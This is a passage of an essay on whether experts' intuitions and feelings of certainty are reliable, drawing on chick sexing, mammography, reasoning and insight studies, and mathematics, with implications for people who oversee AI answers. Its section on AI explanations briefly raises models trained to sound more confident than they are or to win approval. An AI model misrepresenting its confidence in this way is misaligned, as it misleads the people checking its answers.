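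The pictures were also chosen to show rare and difficult types. If the types had appeared as often as they do in real flocks, the professionals would have scored about 84% and the instructed novices about 90%. Sexers spend most of their later years learning the rare types, where the bead's shape is hard to make out and they have to remember what each one looks like. Biederman and Shiffrar guessed that an album of labelled pictures would have saved sexers much of that time, but they did not test this.

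A more important limitation here is that no group of novices practised with feedback but without instructions, so we can't tell from the experiment how long feedback alone would have taken. The sexers' 2.4 months isn't a fair comparison because they were also learning to handle the birds.

### Learning where to look

Horsey argues in *The art of chicken sexing* that people can pick up cues unconsciously, but only from things they are already paying attention to. We learn to tell faces and animals apart without lessons because we naturally attend to them, but we don't naturally attend to a tiny bump inside a chick's vent. Something must first direct a learner's attention there, such as a teacher or a great deal of close observation, and after that repeated exposure can be enough. This would explain why generations of farmers never learned to sex chicks, and how someone who was first shown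 where to look could end up like the sexer who said, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

Chick sexing is probably not a case of learning from feedback alone. Horsey says that teachers explicitly point out the cues. The interviews don't contradict this, because the sexers said only that they had never seen diagrams. They all knew they were looking for the bead, presumably because somebody had told them.

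A consciously learned cue can apparently become automatic with practice. Children learn to read better when someone explicitly teaches them which letters make which sounds, and a few years later they read without noticing the letters. Horsey uses reading as an example himself, but it seems to undercut part of his argument. He thinks that consciously learned cues stay conscious, so an expert's fast, unconscious cues must have been learned unconsciously. Whichever account is right, a trainer should start by showing people where to look.

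### What radiologists see in half a second

Radiologists sometimes feel that a mammogram looks bad before they have found anything wrong with it. Evans, Haygood and colleagues, in *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, tested this feeling by showing experienced radiologists mammograms for half a second each and asking them to rate how abnormal each one was. They measured discrimination with a statistic called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

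d′ = z(share of abnormal images called abnormal) − z(share of normal images called abnormal)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone guessing has a d′ of zero. Someone who flags 72% of the abnormal images and 28% of the normal ones has a d′ of about 1.17. The radiologists scored 1.16 when they saw one breast at a time.

They did no better than chance when they marked the abnormality's location on an outline of the breast. More surprisingly, they could still tell better than chance that something was wrong when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, so they can't have been seeing the tumour itself. Their d′ was then 0.59, which corresponds to about 62% right for someone who favours neither answer.

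Evans and colleagues think the sign is a texture spread through the tissue. When they showed radiologists small patches, each about an eighth of a breast, that did not contain the tumour, d′ fell to between 0.33 and 0.40. If eight such patches carried independent information, a viewer who combined them perfectly would have a d′ √8 times as high, or roughly 0.9 to 1.1, which is close to the radiologists' d′ for a whole breast. The radiologists also did about as well as usual when the images kept only fine detail, and much worse when the images kept only coarse shapes. Ratings of breast density, an obvious candidate for the sign, did not correlate with how abnormal the images seemed.

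*Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) found that radiologists could sometimes sense an abnormality in mammograms that had been read as normal, from women who were diagnosed with cancer at a later screening.

This is a better example of an eye trained without explanation than chick sexing is. No teacher could have described the texture to these radiologists, because researchers are still trying to work out what it is. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* reports that people without medical training do no better than chance, even with unlimited time. Somebody may yet describe the cue in words, or at least in numbers. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* describes measurable image features that partly capture it, so people might be trained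 on features found by AI.

A first impression can be better than chance and still be too unreliable to act on. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues showed 39 breast-imaging doctors the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart, for half a second each time. Only 13 doctors agreed with their own earlier ratings at 0.6 or better, a common minimum for research on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. None reached 0.75, the usual mark of good reliability. Agreement between different doctors was only 0.31. The cancers were hard to spot (each had been missed by one of two radiologists in real screening), so agreement might be better on a typical set. Still, Gandomkar and colleagues advise radiologists to keep searching an image even when it gives them no bad feeling.

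### Training beginners on mammograms

Radiologists differ from other people in more than the number of mammograms they have seen. Shen, Mack and Palmeri (2014) point out in *Studying real-world perceptual expertise* that comparing existing experts with novices can't establish that experience caused the differences between them. To find that out, researchers have to train novices.

In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* (Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans, 2023), 15 people without medical training judged 720 mammograms in each of nine sessions. After every answer, they learned whether they had been right and whether the image was normal. The researchers never told them what to look for or where, so the study is close to a pure test of feedback alone.

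The results were poor. On new images shown for half a second, average d′ rose from 0.27 before training to 0.38 afterwards, or from about 55% to 58% correct. A gain that small could have been due to chance, and a week later d′ was back to 0.26.

Nine of the 15 tended to improve during training, and they also improved on the test images, including those with no visible tumour. That gain had mostly gone a week later too. Raat and colleagues suggest that people have to keep practising to stay sensitive to the sign, and note that radiologists' scores on half-second tests depend on how many cases they read each year rather than on how long they have worked. This explanation is plausible, but the group was small and the researchers identified the nine learners only afterwards.

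The clearest effect of training was that people became more likely to call any image abnormal. The researchers suspect that participants were affected more by missing a cancer than by raising a false alarm. A simpler explanation may be that cancer cases made up 60% of the training images, so answering "abnormal" when in doubt would have been right more often. Feedback can teach people the base rate without teaching them to tell abnormal cases from normal ones. An overseer who learned mostly from bad AI answers might likewise become more suspicious without getting better at telling bad answers from good ones.

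### What pigeons can learn

In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) could be sure that their subjects learned from reward, because pigeons can't understand explanations. The birds looked at an image of breast tissue and pecked one of two coloured buttons, for benign or malignant. They got food for a correct answer, and after a wrong one they saw the same image again until they pecked the correct button.

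The birds went from 50% to 85% correct in 15 days. They might only have memorised the 24 training images, so the researchers then mixed in new ones and gave food whichever button the birds pecked, to avoid teaching them the answers. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Familiar images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| Benign or malignant tissue under the microscope | 87% | 85% |
| Tiny calcium deposits in a mammogram, present or absent | 84% | 72% |
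| Benign or malignant lumps in a mammogram | 74% | 44% |

The pigeons did not learn to judge the lumps, which radiologists also find hard. The best two birds reached about 80% on the training images after 80 days, but even they were guessing on new ones. Anyone who had tested the birds only on familiar images would have concluded that they were slowly becoming skilled.

The birds' success with tissue may have depended partly on a shortcut that happened to work in this set of slides. Cancerous samples tended to be darker and higher in contrast. When the researchers evened out colour and brightness for another group of birds, those birds learned the training images but did worse on new ones than the first group had, although still better than chance. The researchers had also cropped the mammograms to the relevant area, which, on Horsey's account, is much of what a teacher does.

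Levenson and colleagues found that four birds together did far better than any one of them. They scored each image by how many birds called it malignant, and calculated the chance that a random malignant image would outrank a random benign one, known as the area under the curve. It was 0.99 for the group and between 0.73 and 0.85 for the individual birds. The birds had practised on these images, so the 0.99 is weak evidence of how well a group would judge new ones. But pooling should help wherever judges make different mistakes, and the low agreement between radiologists' first impressions suggests that radiologists often do.

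### Perceptual learning modules

Raat's participants saw mammograms in random order and learned only whether each was normal. Philip Kellman, Sally Krasne and others have designed a more efficient kind of practice, the perceptual learning module, a computer program that gives a learner many short classification trials with immediate feedback. The examples within each category vary a great deal, so the learner must find what they have in common. The program tracks her speed and accuracy, brings back the categories she finds difficult, and retires a category after three quick, correct answers in a row.

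DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, tried this on 20 undergraduates with images of skin tissue in five categories, four of disease and one of healthy skin. Training took 45 minutes and about 315 images on average. The students then saw each image for half a second and said whether it was normal. Their d′ was 1.06 overall and 1.03 on images they had never seen, not far below the radiologists' score with mammograms.

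They also had some idea of when to trust themselves. Their d′ was 1.44 when they said they knew the answer and 0.68 when they said they were guessing. The score of 0.68 meets the guessing criterion for unconscious knowledge.

So these students seem to have learned more from 315 images than Raat's did from 6,480. The comparison is rough, because stained skin is probably easier to judge than a grey mammogram, and DiGirolamo and colleagues did not test anyone before training. But their program also highlighted the diseased area after every diseased image, so the students got feedback and were shown where to look, which is the combination Horsey recommends.

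DiGirolamo and colleagues also summarise earlier successes. Krasne's team had used the same module with medical students, whose accuracy rose by about 13% after roughly 17 minutes. In other studies, novices improved in a single day by about 20% at classifying hip fractures, and reached 80% accuracy at identifying appendicitis on new scans.

When the undergraduates had to name the category of a new image at the end of training, they got only 42% right, against 20% for guessing. DiGirolamo and colleagues tested them straight after training, so we don't know whether their skill would have faded as fast as that of Raat's participants. A module seems to be a quick way to start training someone's eye, but they would still need years of real cases to match an expert.

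### Radiologists beside AI in 2026

Even a well-trained radiologist now has to be compared with software. In a large Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the second group, the AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read an image, and helped them find suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

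| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that came to light between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031). The difference in the last row would be the best evidence that women benefit, but it could easily be due to chance. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review.

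A radiologist looked at every image in both groups of the trial, so it does not show that AI reads mammograms better than radiologists. The same review describes another trial in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that AI had a larger area under the curve than radiologists in reader studies (0.87 against 0.81), but performed about as well as radiologists when compared with decisions from real screening. On this evidence, AI is roughly level with radiologists, and adding it to their work finds more cancers than adding a second radiologist does. The Swedish trial recruited its last patients in 2022, so newer systems may well do better.

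Radiologists' first impressions might still catch something that AI misses. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* presents evidence that these impressions add to what either people or machines find in a detailed reading. Raat and colleagues also ran a neural network on their test images, and it did well on visible tumours but had trouble with images that had only the diffuse sign of cancer, although that network is now several years old. A hospital that wanted to use first impressions would have to record them before the radiologist saw the AI's marks. It would probably also need to average the impressions of several radiologists, because one radiologist often judges the same image differently on a second viewing.

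## Whether a feeling of being right shows that one is right

The undergraduates who practised on images of skin tissue discriminated about twice as well when they said they knew the answer as when they said they were guessing. Kahneman felt just as sure about his officer candidates, but his assessments predicted almost nothing. An expert who can't give reasons often has only this feeling of being right to help her decide whether to act or look again, yet the feeling comes partly from evidence and partly from how easily the thought comes to mind.

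### The bat and the ball

Suppose a shop charges $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the price of the bat is a dollar higher than that of the ball. What is the price of the ball?

The answer that comes to mind at once is 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. Writing b for the price of the ball in dollars:

b + (b + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2b = 0.10 and b = 0.05

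So the ball costs 5 cents. The psychologist Shane Frederick gave this problem to students at several American universities. Kahneman and Klein report that about 50% of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the intuitive wrong answer, as did up to 90% at somewhat less selective universities. These students could surely do the arithmetic, and checking takes a few seconds, but $1.10 splits so neatly into a dollar and ten cents that many of them saw no need to check.

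Kahneman and Klein's conclusion that no subjective marker separates correct intuitions from faulty ones may be slightly too strong. In *Meta-Reasoning*, a review of how people monitor their own thinking, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) describe experiments with the bat-and-ball problem and similar problems in which people reported, on average, a stronger sense of error after wrong answers than after right ones. However, the participants had no chance to correct their answers, so it isn't clear that they would have acted on the feeling.

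### How a feeling of rightness stops people thinking

Valerie Thompson and her colleagues study this with a two-response method:

1. The participant gives the first answer that comes to mind, often against a deadline or while keeping something else in memory.
2. She rates how right that answer feels. Thompson calls this the feeling of rightness.
3. She then takes as long as she likes to reconsider, and gives a final answer.

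When the first answer feels right, people spend little time on the third step and rarely change their answer. When it feels doubtful, they think for longer and change it more often. This is an efficient use of effort if the feeling is a good guide to whether the answer is right, but if it isn't, people give the least scrutiny to the mistakes that feel right.

Wason's selection task, a well-known reasoning puzzle, shows that people can feel sure of a wrong answer. People see four cards and a rule such as "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other", and must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right choices are the A and any card showing a number other than 3, because an A on the back of that card would break the rule. Many people choose the A and the 3 instead, because the rule mentions them. When 104 people did a version of this task by the two-response method,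 they chose the cards named in the rule faster than they gave other answers, felt surer of those choices and spent less time rethinking them.

Fluency is psychologists' term for how easily someone perceives, reads or recalls something. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013), the speed of people's first answers reliably predicted how right those answers felt. According to Ackerman and Thompson, quick answers inspire confidence whether or not they are correct.

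Speed isn't always misleading, though, because what comes quickly depends on what a person has learned. *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018) compared people of higher and lower reasoning ability on problems where a stereotype suggested one answer and the statistics another. It reports that the statistics interfered with the abler group's judgements based on the stereotype, which suggests that probabilities came to mind more readily for them. This fits the recognition view well, since enough practice may make the right answer come easily.

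### Easy to read, and heard before

Ease can also come from things unrelated to the answer, such as the colour of the print. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements were in dark blue or red, which stood out, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

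This experiment became famous, but its effect was only about 0.13 of a standard deviation and may not be reliable. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies based on a later experiment of the same kind. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours did make reading easier, but they did not judge those statements any truer. A clear typeface therefore probably does not make AI answers too persuasive.

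Repetition has a larger and better-established effect. People rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. After correcting for signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, they estimated the effect at 0.37 of a standard deviation. If ratings follow a normal curve, someone would rate a repeated statement above a comparable new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

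This bias is modest but hard to avoid. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it persisted when participants were paid to be accurate or already knew the relevant facts. It seems to weaken when people have to judge whether a statement is true the first time they see it. An overseer might therefore do better to question each claim as she reads it than to wait until she has read the whole report.

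Researchers usually explain the truth effect, in which repeated claims seem truer, by fluency, the ease with which people process a familiar claim. The best evidence is that researchers could reverse the effect by teaching people to associate ease with falsehood. Another theory is that repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, and a claim seems true when its ideas fit together. Both theories could be right, and on either one, trusting familiar claims may be reasonable in everyday life, where a true statement probably comes up more often than any particular false one. That trust can mislead people when somebody repeats a claim for reasons other than its truth.

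### Feeling that one understands

People also overestimate how well they understand things, which is a different judgment from whether a claim is true. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again, and their ratings fell. Most had believed they could explain the devices until they tried. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

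The illusion was much stronger for explanations than for facts, procedures or stories. People often find out whether they know a capital city or can follow a recipe, but they seldom have to explain how a zip works. They may also think they already know how it works when they could only work it out with a zip in front of them.

A neonatal nurse who tries and fails to explain her worry about a baby has learned that she lacks an explanation, but her worry may still be a good predictor of infection, so this result doesn't count against it. The result is more troubling for an overseer who reads an AI system's account of how something works and feels that she understands it. She could easily test that feeling by trying to reproduce the account without looking at it.

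### When sudden insight is right

Research on puzzles gives a more favourable picture of the feeling of being right, which has looked rather unreliable so far. In a 2016 study, Carola Salvi and colleagues gave people four kinds of puzzle, with 15 or 16 seconds to solve each one. In one kind, people had to find a word that makes a compound with each of three others, such as "apple" for "crab", "pine" and "sauce". After answering, they said whether the solution had come as a sudden insight or through deliberate analysis. Otto reports in *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right* that 94% of the insight answers to the verbal puzzles were correct, against 78% of the analytic ones. On the visual puzzles, the figures were 78% and 42%.

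Insight answers are right more often than analytic ones, at least on puzzles. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* also reports this for three kinds of word puzzle. On puzzles like "crab, pine, sauce", 63% of insight answers were right, compared with 38% of analytic ones.

Guessing partly explains why insights are right more often than answers worked out step by step. In Salvi's study, 34% of the answers to verbal puzzles given in the last five seconds were wrong, compared with 10% of the earlier ones, and most of the late mistakes came from step-by-step reasoning. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* suggests that this could be because an insight arrives complete or not at all. When time runs out, someone still waiting for an insight has no answer to give, while someone working step by step has a partial answer and may offer it as a guess.

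It also matters when people are asked about the feeling. The psychologist Janet Metcalfe had earlier found that a sudden feeling of being close to a solution often came before a wrong answer. *Insight Is Not in the Problem* points out that Metcalfe's participants rated their closeness before solving the puzzle, while Salvi's reported an insight afterwards. By then they could see whether the answer fitted. Anyone who thinks of "apple" can try it with "crab", "pine" and "sauce" in a second, so some of the certainty that seems to come with an insight may come from this check. An overseer judging a research plan has no comparable check.

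If that is right, insight should be a poorer guide when no answer fits so obviously. McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Aha! Glow*. They gave 100 people both word puzzles and an open-ended task, which was to think of creative uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After each answer, people rated the strength of any insight from 0 to 10. Two judges scored the creative ideas without seeing those ratings.

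On the word puzzles, the average correlation between the strength of a person's insight and the correctness of their answer was 0.59. On the creative task, the correlation between insight and the judges' scores was only 0.16. For each extra point of insight, people's ratings of their own ideas were 0.27 higher on a five-point scale, but the judges' scores were only 0.08 higher. Ideas that came with stronger insight tended to be better, but people greatly overestimated how much better.

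McGuinness and colleagues also reanalysed the diaries of 53 professional writers and 45 physicists, who had recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks and rated it from 1 to 7. Six months later they rated the same ideas again:

| | Rating at the time | Rating six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers' ideas with an "aha" | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers' other ideas | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists' ideas with an "aha" | 3.98 | 4.45 |
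| Physicists' other ideas | 3.16 | 3.80 |

McGuinness and colleagues suggest that physicists' insights hold up better because physicists more often work on problems with one right answer. Even the writers' insights kept a small lead after six months. The diaries are weaker evidence than the experiment, because the two professions differ in many other ways and only the person who had each idea judged it.

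### An "aha" from somewhere else

People can also transfer the feeling of insight from one thing to another. *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which 300 people read factual claims, some with one word scrambled, as in "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". Solving the anagram gave people no evidence about the claim, but those who solved it judged the claim more likely to be true, even when it was false. The effect was largest (0.63 of a standard deviation) when solving the anagram had given them an "aha" moment.

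In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) repeated this with claims that are hard to prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". They had 3,000 people, split into two equal samples, rate the truth of the claims on a 12-point scale. In the first sample, claims averaged 7.21 when the anagram produced an "aha" and 6.35 when it didn't. The gap was almost the same in the second sample.

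These averages don't prove that the "aha" caused the belief. A person who already thinks free will is an illusion may spot "illusion" among the scrambled letters sooner, and enjoy the insight because she agrees with the claim. A second experiment addressed this problem better by randomly assigning 1,564 people to conditions. The group that solved each anagram as part of the claim gave an average rating of 6.94. The group that solved the anagram, waited ten seconds and then saw the claim averaged 5.98, and the group that rated each claim before solving anything averaged 5.97.

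Laukkonen and colleagues conclude that an insight makes a claim seem truer only if the two coincide. But the groups differed in more than the delay, because people in the first had completed the claim themselves, while those in the second had solved a word on its own. Completing a sentence may make it more convincing even without a burst of insight. Still, the experiment shows that some part of solving the puzzle made unrelated beliefs seem truer, and that this is easy to prevent.

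People may be able to tell false insights from true ones to some extent. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, researchers got people thinking about a topic, then showed them anagrams that resembled words on that topic but had other solutions. Many people had an "aha" over the wrong word, but those false insights felt weaker than true ones. A faint "aha" probably deserves more suspicion than a strong one, although someone with no record of her past insights has little to compare it with.

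### Explanations written by AI

The ease people feel when they read an AI system's answer comes partly from how the system writes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well 301 people could judge such answers. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a language model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

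Steyvers and colleagues compared the readers' estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. The table shows the area under the curve, which here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Questions and model | Model's own confidence | Readers of its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
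| Multiple choice, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Multiple choice, PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Trivia, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models contained much better information about which answers were wrong than readers could get from the text. Readers were also overconfident on the multiple-choice questions, but partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, so a reader who expected it to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident.

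In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied how long the explanation was and how sure it sounded. The long explanations were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the area under the curve was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

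Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered readers' confidence, as they should. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Part of the remedy may therefore be to make models' wording match their confidence. This helps only when a model's confidence is lower for answers that might be wrong, and when its developers have not trained it to sound more confident than it is.

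These were older models, and most of the readers had no expertise in the subjects. An expert could compare the text with her own knowledge and might do much better. But later work has supported the basic finding. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported an experiment in which explanations made 308 people rely more on a model's answers, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent. Readers can check sources and look for inconsistencies, but the length of an explanation is not a reason to believe the answer.

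### When the feeling carries information

A feeling of being right is evidence only if it comes more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship:

odds of being right, given the feeling = odds beforehand × (share of right answers that feel right ÷ share of wrong answers that feel right)

Suppose an overseer feels sure about 80% of the right answers she sees and 20% of the wrong ones. Feeling sure then multiplies the odds that an answer is right by four. If half of all the answers are right, the ones she feels sure about will be right 80% of the time. If only one in ten is right, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, and the ones she feels sure about will be right only about 31% of the time. Now suppose better writing makes her feel sure about 80% of the wrong answers too. Feeling sure then no longer changes the odds, even though the feeling is as strong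 as before.

A person's feeling of being right is more reliable when the things that make wrong answers feel wrong are hard to remove without correcting the answer. Printing a word more clearly won't make it fit "crab", but a more confident tone and another paragraph may be enough to make a weak argument feel right. Practice with feedback can teach people to respond to better cues, as it probably did for the students who looked at skin.

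A person can't tell by introspection how well her feeling of being right separates right judgments from wrong ones, because she doesn't know how many of her wrong judgments felt right until somebody tells her which were wrong. To measure this, she has to judge many answers and record how sure she feels each time before she sees the correct answer. The test should include wrong answers in good prose and right answers in clumsy prose, so that she can't score well by rewarding style. Even then, the result applies only to answers like those in the test, and a model trained to win approval may produce a different kind.

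## Whether intuition holds ahead of proof in mathematics and physics

Mathematicians often become convinced of a claim years before anyone proves or refutes it, so their convictions can eventually be checked. In January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with no degree, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy more than a hundred results with almost no proofs, and Hardy had to judge work that he could not have produced himself.

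Hardy described his reactions in a lecture in 1936. He recognised a few of the formulas. He was an expert on integrals and managed to prove two of Ramanujan's, with more trouble than he had expected. But some of the continued fractions, which are fractions nested inside fractions without end, defeated him completely. One of them was:

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + …))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (1 + √5)/2) × e^(2π/5)

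Hardy believed these formulas anyway, because if they were false, "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He also considered fraud, but thought great mathematicians were more common than swindlers of such skill.

Hardy had better reasons to believe the formulas than his remark about imagination suggests. The ones he could recognise or prove were right, which gave him reason to trust Ramanujan on the others. A formula can also be tested numerically without being proved. Both sides of the one above come to 0.998136. Wolfram reports in *Who Was Ramanujan?* that, when checked by computer, essentially all of the letter's formulas turn out to be correct.

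Hardy still wanted proofs. His reply, quoted in MacTutor's *8th February*, sorted Ramanujan's results into those already known or easily deduced, new ones that were mainly curiosities, and new ones that seemed important. Ramanujan was slow to explain his method, and in *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy* (1913), a letter written that April, he said he was shy of describing it because it was so new. Hardy treated Ramanujan's conviction as a reason to look further, much as Detective McFadden treated his hunch.

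Ramanujan was badly wrong about prime numbers. He said he had a function that gave the number of primes below x with an error that stayed small however large x became. The function is accurate for small values of x, but the error does not stay small. Hardy later wrote that Ramanujan's theory of primes was what the theory would be if the Riemann zeta function had no complex zeros.

### When every computed case agrees

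Mathematicians with much better training also went wrong about primes. The number of primes below x is close to the logarithmic integral li(x), which is the area under the curve 1/ln t up to t = x:

| x | Primes below x | li(x) minus that number |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 168 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 78,498 | 130 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 50,847,534 | 1,701 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 37,607,912,018 | 38,263 |

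In every case anyone had computed, li(x) overestimated the number of primes up to x, and many mathematicians believed it always would. In 1914 Hardy's colleague J. E. Littlewood proved that li(x) switches between overestimating and underestimating infinitely often. Nobody has yet identified a specific x at which it underestimates. There is none below 10^19, but there are some near 1.4 × 10^316.

A formula that goes back to Riemann explains why the failure is so hard to find. For large x, approximately:

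number of primes − li(x) ≈ −(√x / ln x) × (1 + sum of 2 sin(γ ln x)/γ)

The sum has one term for each height γ at which the zeta function has a zero above the real axis. The 1 keeps li(x) ahead of the prime count. Each zero adds a wave, but the largest wave reaches only 2/14.13, or about 0.14, so many of them have to line up to outweigh the 1. Ramanujan's theory left out these waves, but Littlewood proved that they sometimes do outweigh it.

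In 1994 Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated, on assumptions that included the Riemann hypothesis, that the number of primes up to x exceeds li(x) for only about 0.00000026 of all x, measured on a logarithmic scale. Someone who checked a million values spread over that scale would probably have found li(x) larger every time. The fact that li(x) was larger in all known cases was therefore very weak evidence that there were no exceptions.

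### Counting curves on the quintic threefold

In 1991, physicists got a right answer by methods that mathematicians could not justify, while a mathematical calculation gave a wrong one. The problem was to count the rational curves (the simplest kind) of each degree on a quintic threefold, a three-dimensional shape defined by an equation of degree five. Geometers had known since the nineteenth century that a typical quintic contains 2,875 straight lines, or curves of degree one. Sheldon Katz had counted 609,250 curves of degree two in 1986.

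String theorists were interested in such shapes as possible hidden dimensions of space. They had found that the shapes seem to come in mirror pairs that lead to the same physics, so a quantity that is hard to calculate on one shape may be easier on its mirror. Candelas and colleagues used the mirror of the quintic to calculate a quantity that governs how strongly particles interact:

5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + …

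On the quintic itself, the same quantity depends on the number of curves. If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of curves of degree one, two and three, the coefficients of q, q² and q³ should be n₁, n₁ + 8n₂ and n₁ + 27n₃. The physicists could then solve for each number in turn:

- n₁ = 2,875
- n₂ = (4,876,875 − 2,875) / 8 = 609,250
- n₃ = (8,564,575,000 − 2,875) / 27 = 317,206,375

The first two matched the known counts. The third came out as a whole number, which would have been unlikely if the series were wrong.

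Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had meanwhile counted the degree-three curves by computer and got 2,682,549,425. Some geometers took the mismatch as a sign that the physicists' method was unsound. Then Ellingsrud and Strømme found an error in their program, and the corrected version gave the physicists' number, 317,206,375. In *Bott's Formula and Enumerative Geometry* (1994), they used a different technique to count curves on several such shapes, and the results again agreed with mirror symmetry. Mathematicians proved the physicists' formula for every degree a few years later, but they also had to settle what the numbers meant. Katz and Morrison (2022), in *Enumerative geometry of the mirror quintic*, put "counts" in quotation marks and define them as the values of certain invariants.

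Intuition came into the physicists' work mainly in deciding which steps to trust. Katz and Cox explain in their book on mirror symmetry that physicists integrate over infinite-dimensional spaces, which is not rigorous mathematics, and presume that a manipulation is valid if it has survived all known tests. But the physicists wrote out a derivation that other people could follow, so the episode is good evidence for careful reasoning without proof and weaker evidence for judgements that nobody can explain. The bug in the computer program was found because two groups had worked on the same number independently.

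### The Italian school

From about 1885, Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and others in the Italian school of algebraic geometry classified algebraic surfaces, relying heavily on geometric insight. Later mathematicians supplied modern proofs and found that most of the classification was right, although the school is the usual example of intuition going wrong.

The school's later work, particularly Francesco Severi's, was less reliable. In 1946 he claimed that a surface of degree six could have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone. Fifty years later Wolf Barth constructed one with 65. David Mumford had disproved one of Severi's broader claims, about collections of points on surfaces, in the late 1960s. By then geometers had spent decades rebuilding the subject, because an outsider could not tell which of the school's theorems had sound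 proofs.

### How much credit insight deserves without proof

In 1993 Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist, and Frank Quinn, a topologist, cited the Italian school as a warning. They welcomed speculation, but wanted authors to label it clearly and leave much of the credit for whoever supplied the proof. Otherwise, they argued, mathematicians have little reason to prove a result already credited to someone else, and students cannot tell which results are safe to build on. One of their examples was William Thurston, who had announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a complete proof.

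Thurston replied in 1994 that the aim of mathematics is for people to understand it, and that formal proof is only one way to get there. Early in his career he had published many theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. The proofs were conventional, but they did not convey how he thought, and other mathematicians soon left the field. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he focused on teaching people his way of thinking, and many of them went on to prove theorems of their own. He thought mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think critically about one another's ideas, and less because they check formal arguments. Grigori Perelman proved Thurston's most ambitious conjecture about three-dimensional spaces in papers he posted in 2002 and 2003.

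Thurston was describing people who could question him and learn to see what he saw. Jaffe and Quinn were more worried about people who only want to use a result and can't tell a justified conviction from a mistaken one. Their demand for labels seems right for those people, even if Thurston was right about how specialists learn.

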